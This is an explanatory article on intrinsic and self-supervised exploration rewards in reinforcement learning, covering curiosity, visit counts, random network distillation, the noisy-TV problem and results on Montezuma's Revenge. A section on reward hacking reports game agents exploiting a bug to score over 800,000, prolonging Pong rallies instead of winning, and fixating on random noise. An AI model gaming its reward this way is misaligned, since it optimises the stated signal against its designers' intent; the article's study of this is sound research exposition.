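# Self-Supervised Rewards for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: Emergent Behaviour and Unintended Strategies

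## Sparse rewards and the rewards an agent computes for itself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it a numerical reward. The designer usually ties that reward to a task, such as scoring points in a game or getting a robot to pick up the right object. This works well when the agent earns rewards often. But if it is rewarded only for success and success is rare, an agent that starts out acting at random may train for a very long time without earning a reward, and so without learning anything. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to solve this problem by adding a reward that the agent computes from its own experience, for example for encountering something unfamiliar or gaining control over its surroundings. Such rewards have led some agents to learn useful skills that nobody programmed,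 and others to stay indefinitely in front of a screen showing random pictures.

### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent finds itself in a state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and returns a reward. In a video game the state might be the picture on the screen and the action a push of the joystick. The cycle repeats until the episode ends, for example when the player dies. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. The usual aim, as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, set it out, is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

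r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less later rewards count. A reward of 1 on the twentieth step adds 0.83 to the return when γ = 0.99, but only 0.14 when γ = 0.9.

There are two common ways to search for a good policy. A value-based learner estimates the return that will follow each action in each state and prefers the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient learner runs its current policy, compares the returns that followed different actions, and makes the actions with better-than-expected returns more probable. The standard policy-gradient method in this literature is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Both approaches rely on differences in return, so they have no basis for preferring one action over another if every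 episode returns zero.

A task reward marks success at what the designer wants. It is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere, for example when the agent receives it only on completing the task.

### The combination lock

Suppose a lock opens after n correct left-or-right choices in a row. A wrong choice ends the attempt, and the agent gets a reward only if the lock opens. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2^n, which is one attempt in 32 for n = 5, one in 1,024 for n = 10, and one in 1,048,576 for n = 20. In 100,000 attempts at the twenty-step lock, a random agent has about a 9% chance of opening it at least once.

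The agent does not improve during this long wait, because an attempt with nineteen correct choices and a mistake at the end earns zero, the same as an attempt with a mistake at the start. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which traces the lock back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons, points out that a value-based learner's estimates all stay at zero until the first complete success. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) concludes more generally that a learner that does not adapt its exploration needs a number of episodes that grows like 2^n, while suitably designed methods need a number that grows only polynomially with the length of the task and the number of states and actions.

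An exploration bonus can help an agent do much better. Failed attempts give the agent no information about reward, but they do show how far it got, and a bonus for reaching a new position lets the agent learn from them. Each position has only two choices, so when one fails, the other must be right. An agent that remembers this and returns to its furthest position fails at most twenty times, so it opens the lock by the twenty-first attempt.

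It is also a very favourable case, because the calculation assumes that the agent can tell the positions apart, that a choice always has the same effect, and that the agent remembers everything perfectly. Researchers have built harder locks that relax these assumptions. The lock in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) reverses the effect of an action with probability 0.1 and mixes random bits into the agent's observations. The "diabolical" lock in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers ten actions at each step and adds misleading rewards. An agent acting at random on this lock gets the best reward with probability 10^-100, which is too small for any amount of computing power to overcome.

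Experiments on such locks show that a bonus helps, at least at the lengths tested. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) reports that a policy-gradient learner with a bonus for prediction errors solved a lock at lengths of five and ten steps. The same experiments included a method that uses the rewards following observations to learn which observations to treat as equivalent. Sparse rewards deprive this method of a signal too, because until it finds a reward, its objective favours treating all observations as the same.

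### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known natural example of a lock is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player moves a figure through a labyrinth of rooms, jumps over obstacles, climbs ladders, avoids monsters and collects keys and jewels. Only collecting items and a few similar events add to the score. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) explains that even the first points require a long and consistent sequence of actions, which makes learning by simple random exploration "virtually impossible".

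The deep Q-network (DQN), a value-based learner that uses a neural network to play Atari games from screen images, showed how serious this problem was. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains that DQN's results were reported on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of a professional human games tester. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, Montezuma's Revenge was the only game in the original DQN work on which the network got 0% of the average human score. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) lists the raw scores for that game as 0 for DQN, an average of 4.2 for a later system called Gorila, and 4,367 for a human expert.

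Expert demonstrations can help an agent learn when rewards are sparse, but copying them is not always enough. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezuma's Revenge* (2018) reports that a policy trained to copy near-perfect human games, with scores above 30,000, achieved only 575 points. Agents that used demonstrations to guide their own trial and error consistently scored above 27,000. Many tasks have no expert available to provide demonstrations, which makes a reward that the agent can compute without help attractive.

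### Intrinsic rewards and self-supervised rewards

An *intrinsic reward* is one the designer adds for its effect on behaviour or learning, not because it marks success at the task. A *self-supervised reward* is one the agent computes from its own experience, without labels or scores from people. The first term describes the reward's purpose, and the second describes where its value comes from.

Most of the rewards in this field are both intrinsic and self-supervised. For example, an agent playing a game might predict the next screen image and receive a reward equal to its prediction error. This reward is self-supervised because it needs no human scorer, and intrinsic because prediction error is not the goal of the game. A reward can also be only one of the two. If people mark the moments that look interesting in recordings of a robot, and the designer rewards the robot for those moments to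 make it explore, the reward is intrinsic but not self-supervised. A robot might instead compare its camera image with a photograph of a tidy table and receive a reward for the match. That reward is self-supervised because the robot computes it, but it is not intrinsic because it marks success at the task.

Not all authors draw the line here. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic if it depends only on what the agent observes during its lifetime and uses no hidden properties of the environment. This is closer to "self-supervised" as used above. Aubret and colleagues cite a stricter definition from Oudeyer and Kaplan, which requires the reward to come from comparing pieces of information regardless of their meaning. Under that definition, hunger is an extrinsic motive even though it arises inside the body.

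A prediction-error reward is calculated from the pixels of an on-screen game score in the same way as from any other pixels, regardless of what the score means. OpenAI notes that a change in the score yields such a reward only if the game displays the score and the change is hard to predict.

### Putting the two rewards together

The usual way to use an intrinsic reward is to add it to the task reward:

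r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

The designer chooses β, which sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the task reward. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1, once, and an agent can instead stand in a corner and collect an intrinsic reward of 1 on each of a thousand steps. Without discounting, the corner yields 1,000β, so any β above 0.001 makes it more rewarding than the task. Designers can lower β, but if it is too small, the intrinsic reward no longer steers the agent. They can also choose an intrinsic reward that fades as the corner becomes familiar. Potential-based shaping, a special form of added reward, leaves the best policies unchanged whatever its size.

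The formula covers cases where the intrinsic reward is an exploration bonus. Success then means a higher task score, and the bonus only helps the agent achieve it.

Researchers can also drop the task reward and train on the intrinsic reward alone. OpenAI and collaborators at UC Berkeley did this in more than 50 environments, mostly games. The agent received only the next observation, without the score or any signal that the episode had ended. The researchers still used the score to measure what the agent had learned by accident. Behaviour ranged from seemingly random actions to deliberate interaction with objects.

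Finally, training on an intrinsic reward can prepare an agent for later tasks. The agent first practises without a task, and the practice succeeds if the agent then learns a task more quickly. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* suggests that an intrinsic reward may drive an agent to acquire a skill that has no immediate use but could have one later.

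A result for one of these uses may not carry over to another. A high score with a bonus does not show that the bonus alone would have been enough for the agent to learn to play, since the agent may have learned mostly from the task reward once it found it. An agent that behaves impressively with no task reward may or may not learn its next task any faster.

### When is a behaviour emergent?

Papers on intrinsic reward often describe their agents' behaviour as emergent. The word needs a test if it is to mean more than "surprising", and a workable one has three conditions: the reward does not specify the behaviour, no demonstration showed it, and an observer would recognise it as a definite behaviour rather than a twitch.

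In Pong, for example, OpenAI trained one agent to control both paddles with prediction error as its only reward. The agent learned to keep the ball in play through long rallies. The play was recognizable as table tennis, although the reward was not defined in terms of balls, paddles or rallies and the agent saw no human games.

Mario is a more doubtful example of behaviour that the reward did not specify. Under the same kind of reward, and without demonstrations, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, all of which are easy to recognise as skilled play. The details of a new area are impossible to predict, so the agent is rewarded for reaching new areas, which is more or less what progress in Mario consists of. Advancing through the levels is therefore close to what the reward already specifies. The boss fights are a better example, because no part of the reward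 refers to opponents, although beating a boss also opens the way to new scenery.

Behaviour that is emergent in this sense is not necessarily useful. When OpenAI trained the Pong agent against the game's built-in opponent, the agent played to prolong the game rather than to win.

### Reward hacking comes from the same process

Reward hacking means earning a high score on the stated reward in a way the designer did not intend, and it does not require an intrinsic reward. In a number of runs, the demonstration-guided agents that learned to play Montezuma's Revenge found a previously unreported bug in the game and used it to score more than 800,000 points. These were by far the best runs by the stated reward, even though they were no longer attempts to get through the labyrinth.

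Intrinsic rewards add further ways for this to happen, and two of OpenAI's examples show that the same kind of reward can lead to good or bad outcomes. In Bowling, an agent with no task reward came to play better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score. The researchers attribute this to the scoreboard, which flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict, so strikes brought intrinsic reward. In a simulated maze, the researchers put up a television that played random channels. These were also hard to predict, and the agent got stuck watching them.

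In both Bowling and the maze, the same learning process made actions that led to unpredictable images more frequent. Those images happened to follow good play in Bowling but not in the maze. Inspecting the learning algorithm would not reveal which behaviour the designer would welcome, because that depends on the designer's purpose and on where surprises occur in the environment. A behaviour can also be both emergent and a hack, as the endless Pong rallies would be for a designer who wanted the agent to win.

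### From artificial curiosity to deep learning

The idea predates the deep networks that made it popular. In a retrospective on his own work, Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first version to 1990. One neural network, the world model, learned to predict what would happen next, and a second network, the controller, chose actions. The controller's intrinsic reward was proportional to the world model's errors, so it received more reward in situations that the model could not yet predict.

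A year later, Schmidhuber changed what the controller was rewarded for. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) described a controller that seeks out situations where it has learned to expect to learn something. Pure noise produces prediction errors forever, but the controller can't get better at predicting it, so a reward for learning should soon stop.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner took up a similar idea in developmental robotics, which takes the spontaneous exploration of infants as its model. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* summarises their account of curiosity as a drive to maximise learning progress. Oudeyer and Kaplan also sorted the growing number of proposals into families, which *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* reviews. These include knowledge-based rewards, which depend on how well the agent can model its surroundings,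 and competence-based rewards, which depend on what it can do there.

Deep learning then allowed researchers to test these ideas in large environments and compare their results on public benchmarks. After DQN failed on Montezuma's Revenge, many researchers treated progress on the game as a measure of progress in exploration generally. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, rewarded an agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed random network, and their agent passed the average human score. That November, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, declared the game solved. The wider problem of exploration remains, and eight years later Belikov still gives particular attention to when intrinsic rewards fail to keep an agent exploring.

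## Rewarding what is unfamiliar: prediction error, visit counts and learning

An agent that earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations needs a way to measure how unfamiliar they are. It can count how often it has visited a place, check how badly it predicts what happens there, or estimate how much it is still learning. These measures largely agree in a small, orderly world but diverge when the world contains something random, so an agent may explore well under one measure and get stuck under another.

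### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

r_intrinsic = β / √N(s)

The bonus is β on the first visit to a state, β/10 on the hundredth and β/100 on the ten-thousandth. It shrinks with the square root of the visit count because the typical error of an average of N independent noisy samples is proportional to 1/√N. The bonus therefore roughly follows how wrong the agent's estimates for that state may still be.

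Counting visits to each state works well on a combination lock with twenty positions, but it fails on a video game, where a single changed pixel makes a new state. Almost every screen then has a count of one, so almost every screen earns the same bonus.

In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues got round this with pseudo-counts. They trained a density model, which gives each screen a probability according to how much it resembles the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen just before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model simply counted, then after n screens in total these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives the pseudo-count:

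N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the density model gives a screen probability 0.02. If seeing the screen once more raises this to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9, so the screen is nearly new to the model. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The agent uses the pseudo-count N̂ in place of N(s) in the bonus, so a screen it has never seen can count as familiar because it looks like many others. This helps only if the density model treats the right screens as alike.

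### Errors of a forward model

A forward model is a learned predictor of the next state from the current state and action. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define a reward from it as the surprisal of what happened, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it:

r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t)

Here x_t is the observation, a_t is the action, and φ is a network that turns a screen into a shorter list of numbers, its features. If the model's predictions follow a bell curve of fixed width, the surprisal reduces to a squared error, apart from constants:

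r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

where f(x_t, a_t) is the forward model's prediction. The reward is high where the model has had little practice, and also where events are hard to predict for any other reason. Researchers usually call an agent trained on it "curious".

The choice of features φ matters a lot because a model that predicts raw pixels can make most of its errors on small details that have nothing to do with the game. Burda and colleagues look for features that are compact enough to predict easily and sufficient to capture everything important. They also want the features to stay stable during training, because a reward that keeps changing is hard to learn from. Pixels are sufficient and stable but not compact.

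The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns its features from a second prediction task. An inverse model receives the features of two consecutive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them, and φ is trained to make this prediction easier. Suppose a robot turns left while clouds drift past a window. Training pushes φ to encode the shift in the whole view, which reveals the turn, but not to encode the clouds, which don't help identify the action. The forward model predicts only these features, so the agent gets no reward for failing to predict the clouds.

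The same property can also make φ leave out something important, such as a bridge that opens on a timer, because it carries no information about the agent's last action. The method also does not remove randomness that the agent triggers itself. If pressing a button changes the picture on a screen at random, the change is evidence of the press, so φ may keep it.

A much cruder alternative is to turn screens into features using a network with random weights that never change, which keeps the features stable. These features may lose important information, but Burda and colleagues found that they often worked about as well as learned ones.

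### Predicting a fixed random network

Random network distillation does away with predicting the future. Two networks look at the same observation. The first, the target f, keeps its random initial weights for ever. The second, the predictor f̂, learns to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent meets. The reward is the remaining error:

r_t = ‖f̂(x_{t+1}) − f(x_{t+1})‖²

A network usually makes smaller errors on inputs like those it has trained on, so its error in predicting the target's output behaves like a soft visit count, even though that output has no meaning of its own.

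OpenAI arrived at this design by listing the reasons a prediction can be wrong: the predictor may not have been trained on anything similar, the outcome may be random, or the predictor may lack the information or capacity to get it right. Only the first is related to novelty. The target network always gives the same output for the same screen, which rules out the second, and a predictor with the target's architecture can in principle match it, which rules out the third. OpenAI concluded that the method was "immune to the noisy-TV problem", in which a prediction-error reward draws the agent to randomness that can never be learned. The argument is sound for a television that keeps repeating its pictures, but weaker for one that always shows new pictures, since each is an unfamiliar input to the predictor.

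The method's success depends on small details. The target cannot adapt to the scale of its inputs, so its output hardly varies when they are badly scaled. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean from each input, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result between −5 and 5. They also estimate intrinsic and task returns separately, so that the intrinsic return can continue after the player dies while the task return stops. An agent that dies attempting a risky jump therefore does not lose all its future bonuses. According to OpenAI, such details made the difference between an agent that never left the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and one that could complete the first level.

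### Disagreement, information gain and learning progress

Another family of rewards tries to separate what the agent does not know yet (epistemic uncertainty) from what nobody could know (aleatoric uncertainty). For example, enough throws of a die will show whether it is fair, but the next throw of a fair die is still unpredictable.

Ensemble disagreement uses K forward models that start from different random weights. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

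r_t = (1/K) Σ_k ‖f_k(x_t, a_t) − f̄(x_t, a_t)‖²

where f̄ is the average prediction. In unfamiliar territory the models have nothing to hold them together and their guesses differ. Now let them predict a coin that lands on 0 or 1. After enough practice they all predict 0.5. Each prediction has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, for ever, but the models agree with one another and the reward is zero.

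Information gain is a more direct measure. The agent holds beliefs about the parameters θ of its model, and the reward is the distance that one observation moves those beliefs:

r_t = KL( p(θ | h_t, a_t, x_{t+1}) ‖ p(θ | h_t) )

Here h_t is everything the agent has observed up to step t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If a coin's bias is unknown and every value is equally plausible at the start, the first toss yields 0.28 bits of information about the bias on average. If the coin turns out to be roughly fair, the 101st toss yields about 0.007 bits, although its surprisal is still about 1 bit.

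Nobody can compute these beliefs exactly for a neural network with millions of parameters. Researchers have to approximate them, for example with an ensemble (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022, *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*). Disagreement among the ensemble's members is in effect a substitute for information gain that is easier to compute, but it is only as good as the approximation.

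Learning progress, Schmidhuber's idea from 1991, avoids beliefs altogether. It is the difference between the average prediction error E some time ago and the average error now:

r_t = E_{t−k} − E_t

When the reward is the drop in average prediction error, an agent whose error in a room falls from 4 bits to 3 receives a reward of 1, while an agent that watches noise receives nothing because its error doesn't fall. In practice, the earlier and later averages both fluctuate, so the agent needs many samples from similar situations to distinguish progress from chance. The reward also starts at zero for anything too hard to improve on quickly, so an agent may leave such a problem just before it would have begun to learn.

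### Fifty-four environments without a score

The plain forward-model reward has been tested more broadly than the others. Burda and colleagues tested it, mostly without a task reward, in the fifty-odd environments mentioned earlier: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robotics tasks and two three-dimensional mazes. The agents learned with PPO from screen images, usually with 128 copies of the environment running in parallel.

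Burda and colleagues withheld the end-of-episode signal because it can reveal information about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough to produce a high score. Without the signal, the agent's death is treated as an ordinary transition between screens.

The agents still avoided dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which earned little reward because they had seen it many times and could predict it well. In Breakout, death also restored the familiar, even wall of bricks, while each successful hit left a more irregular pattern. The agent therefore kept the ball in play and collected points as a by-product. The reward has no term for survival, so avoiding death is an emergent behaviour by the test set out earlier.

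Burda and colleagues compared the agents' scores with those of an agent acting at random to measure how much they had learned. Curious agents did better than random in 75% of the Atari games with features learned by predicting the action, and in 70% with random features. An appendix gives slightly lower figures, 71% and 67%, for most of the training period. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents' scores approached those of agents trained on the score itself. In other games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random.

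Burda and colleagues suggest that the good results are due to how games are designed. Designers keep human players interested by making skilled play lead to new sights, so rewarding an agent for new sights also encourages skilled play. If so, the results are better evidence about games made for people than about environments in general.

Pixels did badly everywhere, as expected, but features learned from predicting the action surprisingly beat random features in only 55% of the Atari games. Learned features had a clearer advantage when agents moved to new levels of Mario. Agents that had practised on the first level learned the second faster with either kind of feature, but only the learned features still helped on the third level, which has a different colour scheme.

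Computing power also made a large difference. When Burda and colleagues raised the number of parallel Mario games from 128 to 2,048, the agent explored much more of the game and discovered 11 levels. Each update then used sixteen times as much experience, so the result does not show that curiosity is an efficient way to learn.

In Pong, one network played both sides, choosing a pair of actions at each step. The same agent won and lost every point, which made the score meaningless, so Burda and colleagues measured episode length instead. The rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the emulator, which began to cycle through random background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

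In the robotics tasks, an agent controlling a paddle learned to intercept and strike two balls, and a four-legged robot developed something like a walk. The evidence for the walk is a video, because the usual metric, distance along a track, poorly measures walking when the robot can move in any direction.

The study provides less evidence about adding a curiosity bonus to a task reward. Burda and colleagues report that the bonus helped in four of five Atari games with sparse rewards, but they had not tuned its weight and describe the differences as small. In Venture, three runs with the bonus averaged 416 points with a standard error of 416, which is only possible if one run scored and the other two got nothing.

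### The noisy-television problem

Suppose a maze contains a television, and a button switches it to one of 32 channels with equal probability. The best possible forward model gives each channel a probability of 1/32. Its surprisal is

−log₂(1/32) = 5 bits

at every press, and further watching cannot lower it. The maze itself is deterministic. Once the model has learned that a left turn leads to the red corridor, it gives that outcome a probability close to 1, and the surprisal falls towards zero.

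An agent that maximises discounted return compares these two streams of reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the button for ever is worth 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 bits. A newly opened wing of the maze that gives 20 bits on each of twenty steps, and nothing afterwards, is worth about 364 bits. The agent therefore prefers the television, although each of those twenty steps is four times as surprising as a button press. Training the forward model better would make the problem worse, because the maze would become predictable sooner while the television stayed as unpredictable as before.

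Burda and colleagues point out that the same effect occurs without a truly random source if the model is too small or the agent cannot see the cause of an event.

Burda and colleagues had seen no such trap in their games, so they built one in a maze of nine rooms. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the last room and nothing before that. Agents with only this task reward never reached the last room, but agents that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then placed a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random.

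The television drastically slowed learning, both with random features and with features learned from predicting the action. With long enough training, some agents still came to reach the goal consistently. The task reward presumably helped, since an agent that has found the goal has a reason to walk past the screen.

Similar traps occur in games that nobody has modified to create them. To stop Atari agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, researchers often train them with "sticky actions", meaning that the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues found that an agent with a forward-model bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether the next step would carry the agent across the boundary, and each crossing changed the whole screen.

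Mavor-Parker and colleagues identified another trap in Bank Heist, a game in which the player robs banks in a maze while police cars give chase. The banks move to random places whenever the player leaves the maze and comes back. An agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's reward kept entering and leaving the maze, dropping dynamite as it went. It could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode.

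### Testing the remedies

With 32 fixed pictures, most of the alternatives to prediction error work in theory. After 3,200 presses, the agent has seen each picture about a hundred times, and a count bonus has fallen to a tenth of its original value. A random-network predictor can memorise the 32 outputs. The members of an ensemble all learn to predict the average picture, and information gain and learning progress fall to zero.

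Random static is much harder. A black-and-white screen of 84 by 84 pixels has 2^7056 possible patterns, so the agent will never see the same one twice. Every exact count stays at one, and a random-network predictor succeeds only if it generalises from old static to new.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested the remedies in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds with rooms and doors, against noise that the agent could switch on. Whenever the agent chose a certain action, random values replaced about half of its next observation. Random network distillation explored well without the noise but badly with it, while ensemble disagreement still explored well when the noise was present.

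They then trained agents in Mario and Space Invaders on intrinsic reward alone, with an extra action that replaced the next frame with randomly chosen photographs. This time the noise trapped agents using ensembles, as well as those using random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. In Mario, ensembles did considerably worse still when uniform static replaced the photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that these methods stop measuring epistemic uncertainty when the trap contains many different states. OpenAI's claim of immunity therefore holds only for noise that the predictor can learn to recognise, and success in a grid world is weak evidence that a method will work in a visually rich environment.

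Their own remedy is a forward model that predicts how uncertain the outcome is, along with the outcome itself. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance:

r_t = ‖x_{t+1} − μ̂_{t+1}‖² − η Tr(Σ̂_{t+1})

Here μ̂ is the predicted next observation, Tr(Σ̂) is the sum of the predicted variances of its parts, and η sets how much of the variance to subtract. If the error on the television averages 25 and the model has learned to predict a variance of 25, the reward averages zero. If the model wrongly predicts that a door is locked, the error is large and the predicted variance is small, so the agent still receives a reward.

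Agents with this reward explored MiniGrid almost as well with the noise as without it, and in the two video games they were the only agents the noise did not severely impair. In Bank Heist, agents using a pixel version of the reward discovered that the police leave drivers alone if they rob no banks, which let them explore the maze for very long episodes. Two of five runs covered the maze extremely well, two did well, and in the fifth the agent stopped exploring.

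The remedy has drawbacks. Without noise, the pixel version did no better than ordinary pixel prediction, which random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module both beat. The method also needs a setting for how readily prediction errors are attributed to chance. In MiniGrid with the noise, the agent found 92 new states at one value of this setting and only 5 when the value was ten times as large. The predicted variance is also least reliable in places unlike anything in the training data, and those are the places an exploring agent should visit.

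A different approach is to learn features that leave the noise out. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, in *BYOL-Explore*, train a network to predict its own future features. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the same network. If g is the prediction for a later observation and f is the copy's output for it, both scaled to length 1, the loss is

L = ‖g − f‖²

The agent trains the predictor to minimise this loss, and receives the same loss as its reward for choosing actions. The copy's output is close to random at first, but the copy slowly takes on what the predictor has learned, and the features come to hold whatever helps to predict the future. Fresh noise does not help with prediction, so the network can leave it out of the features.

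Guo and colleagues tested this on a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a panel of noise beside the game. The noise changed whenever the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore learned as it had without the noise, while an agent with random network distillation kept choosing to do nothing, and its score stayed flat. However, Guo and colleagues describe the noise as simple and say their method is not designed to cope fully with random environments, such as those with sticky actions. Their Atari results come from games without sticky actions.

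Better features also helped where noise was not the difficulty. BYOL-Explore was tested on eight tasks in a three-dimensional world, where the agent has to use objects in the right order to reach an apple. It did well on five and outperformed people on four. Random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module scored no points on most of the tasks, though random network distillation matched BYOL-Explore on one that mainly required navigation. Guo and colleagues infer that predicting random features encourages an agent to move around but gives it little reason to handle objects.

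### The scores on Montezuma's Revenge

Pseudo-counts brought the first large advance on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues' DQN agent with this bonus explored 15 rooms, averaged about 3,700 points and reached 6,600 at best. Random network distillation averaged 8,152 in 2018, compared with an average human score of 4,753. Burda and colleagues tested it on six hard games against PPO without a bonus and against an otherwise identical method that used a forward-model bonus.

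| Game | No bonus | Forward-model error | Random network distillation | Earlier best | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,813 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

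In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-model bonus did worse than no bonus because the agent shuttled between two rooms. Plain PPO did better than one would expect in a game known to be hard, because a random agent finds the first key about once in a few hundred thousand steps, which is often enough when training covers nearly two billion frames. The choice of bonus made little difference in Solaris and Gravitar, and no agent found a positive reward in Pitfall!.

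The average score rose to 10,070 with 1,024 parallel games. In a smaller but longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms, completed the first level and scored 17,500. The agent found up to 21 rooms when trained without any task reward, so the bonus alone accounts for much of the exploration.

It also led to unintended behaviour. Once the agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull, slipping between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues think this may be because such moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

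The agent could not plan far ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key is used up when it opens a door. To get through the last two doors, a player has to save two keys and give up the points for opening easier doors earlier. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and the agent saved them only by accident.

Go-Explore then far exceeded these scores. It keeps a memory of the varied states it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there, much like the agent that returns to its furthest position in the combination lock. Agent57, from 2020, beat the human average on this game but not the 10,070 points of the largest runs with random network distillation. It keeps a memory of the current episode and learns how to balance short-term against long-term rewards. Agent57 builds on Never Give Up, an agent that includes random network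 distillation. Guo and colleagues report that a larger version of BYOL-Explore also exceeds human scores on the ten hardest exploration games, including this one, with a simpler design than Go-Explore or Agent57.

### A bonus for an unpredictable future

The rewards so far concern the present observation or the one that follows it. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, look further ahead. Their method, C-TeC, uses contrastive learning, which trains representations so that true pairs score higher than mismatched pairs. A true pair consists of a state and action together with a state that the agent reached later in the same attempt. A mismatched pair takes its later state from elsewhere in the data. One network φ represents the state and action, another network ψ represents the later state s_f, and training brings the two representations of a true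 pair close together. The reward is the distance that remains:

r_t = ‖φ(s_t, a_t) − ψ(s_f)‖

In the robotics experiments the later state lies about a hundred steps ahead on average.

If the networks captured all the probabilities exactly, the expected reward would equal −KL( p(s_f | s_t, a_t) ‖ p(s_f) ), where p(s_f) is the distribution of later states across all the stored experience. Suppose that experience is spread evenly over four rooms. An action that always leads to the same room has a divergence of 2 bits and earns −2, while an action that leaves all four rooms equally likely earns 0, the highest possible value. The agent therefore favours actions after which it could still end up in many of the places it has already seen.

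The formula also suggests why random channels should not attract the agent. If all 32 channels are equally likely whatever it did before, the factor 1/32 appears in both probabilities and cancels, so the 5 bits add nothing to the reward.

Mohamed and colleagues trained agents without a task reward in two mazes, one for a four-legged robot and one for a humanoid, and in a task with a robot arm and a cube. They counted how many different positions each agent, or the cube, reached. C-TeC reached more positions than random network distillation, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Active Pre-training, a method that rewards distance between learned representations. In Craftax, a Minecraft-like survival game, C-TeC unlocked more achievements than random network distillation, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and a more recent count-based bonus. Only the humanoid trained with C-TeC learned to leave its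 maze by jumping over the wall.

C-TeC's margin over the older bonuses may be partly due to its larger networks. Its layers had 1,024 units, while those of random network distillation had 256, as did those of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in Craftax. All the methods also used lists of positions, joint angles or game facts as input instead of images, whereas random network distillation became known for its results on images. Mohamed and colleagues leave images to future work, so C-TeC has no score on Montezuma's Revenge to compare with those of the other methods.

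C-TeC had mixed results against ETD, a 2025 method that also learns how far apart states are in time. ETD rewards an agent for being many steps away from everywhere it has been in the current episode. The two methods performed about equally in the four-legged robot's maze. C-TeC did better in the humanoid's maze, though its results varied more between runs, and much better in Crafter, another survival game. ETD did better with the robot arm.

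The evidence that C-TeC copes with noise is weaker than the argument that it should. Mohamed and colleagues placed a region of random colours in a large grid world, and the C-TeC agent still visited every cell. They compared its coverage only with the maximum possible, and did not test another bonus in the same grid. The result may also not hold outside grid worlds, since favourable results for ensembles in MiniGrid did not hold in video games.

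Unlike the older bonuses, C-TeC's reward also does not fade to zero as the agent covers its world. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason for the agent's wide coverage. It could be a drawback for an agent that also has a task, because the bonus would keep competing with the task reward. Mohamed and colleagues have not yet combined C-TeC with a task reward.

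## How curious agents come to handle objects

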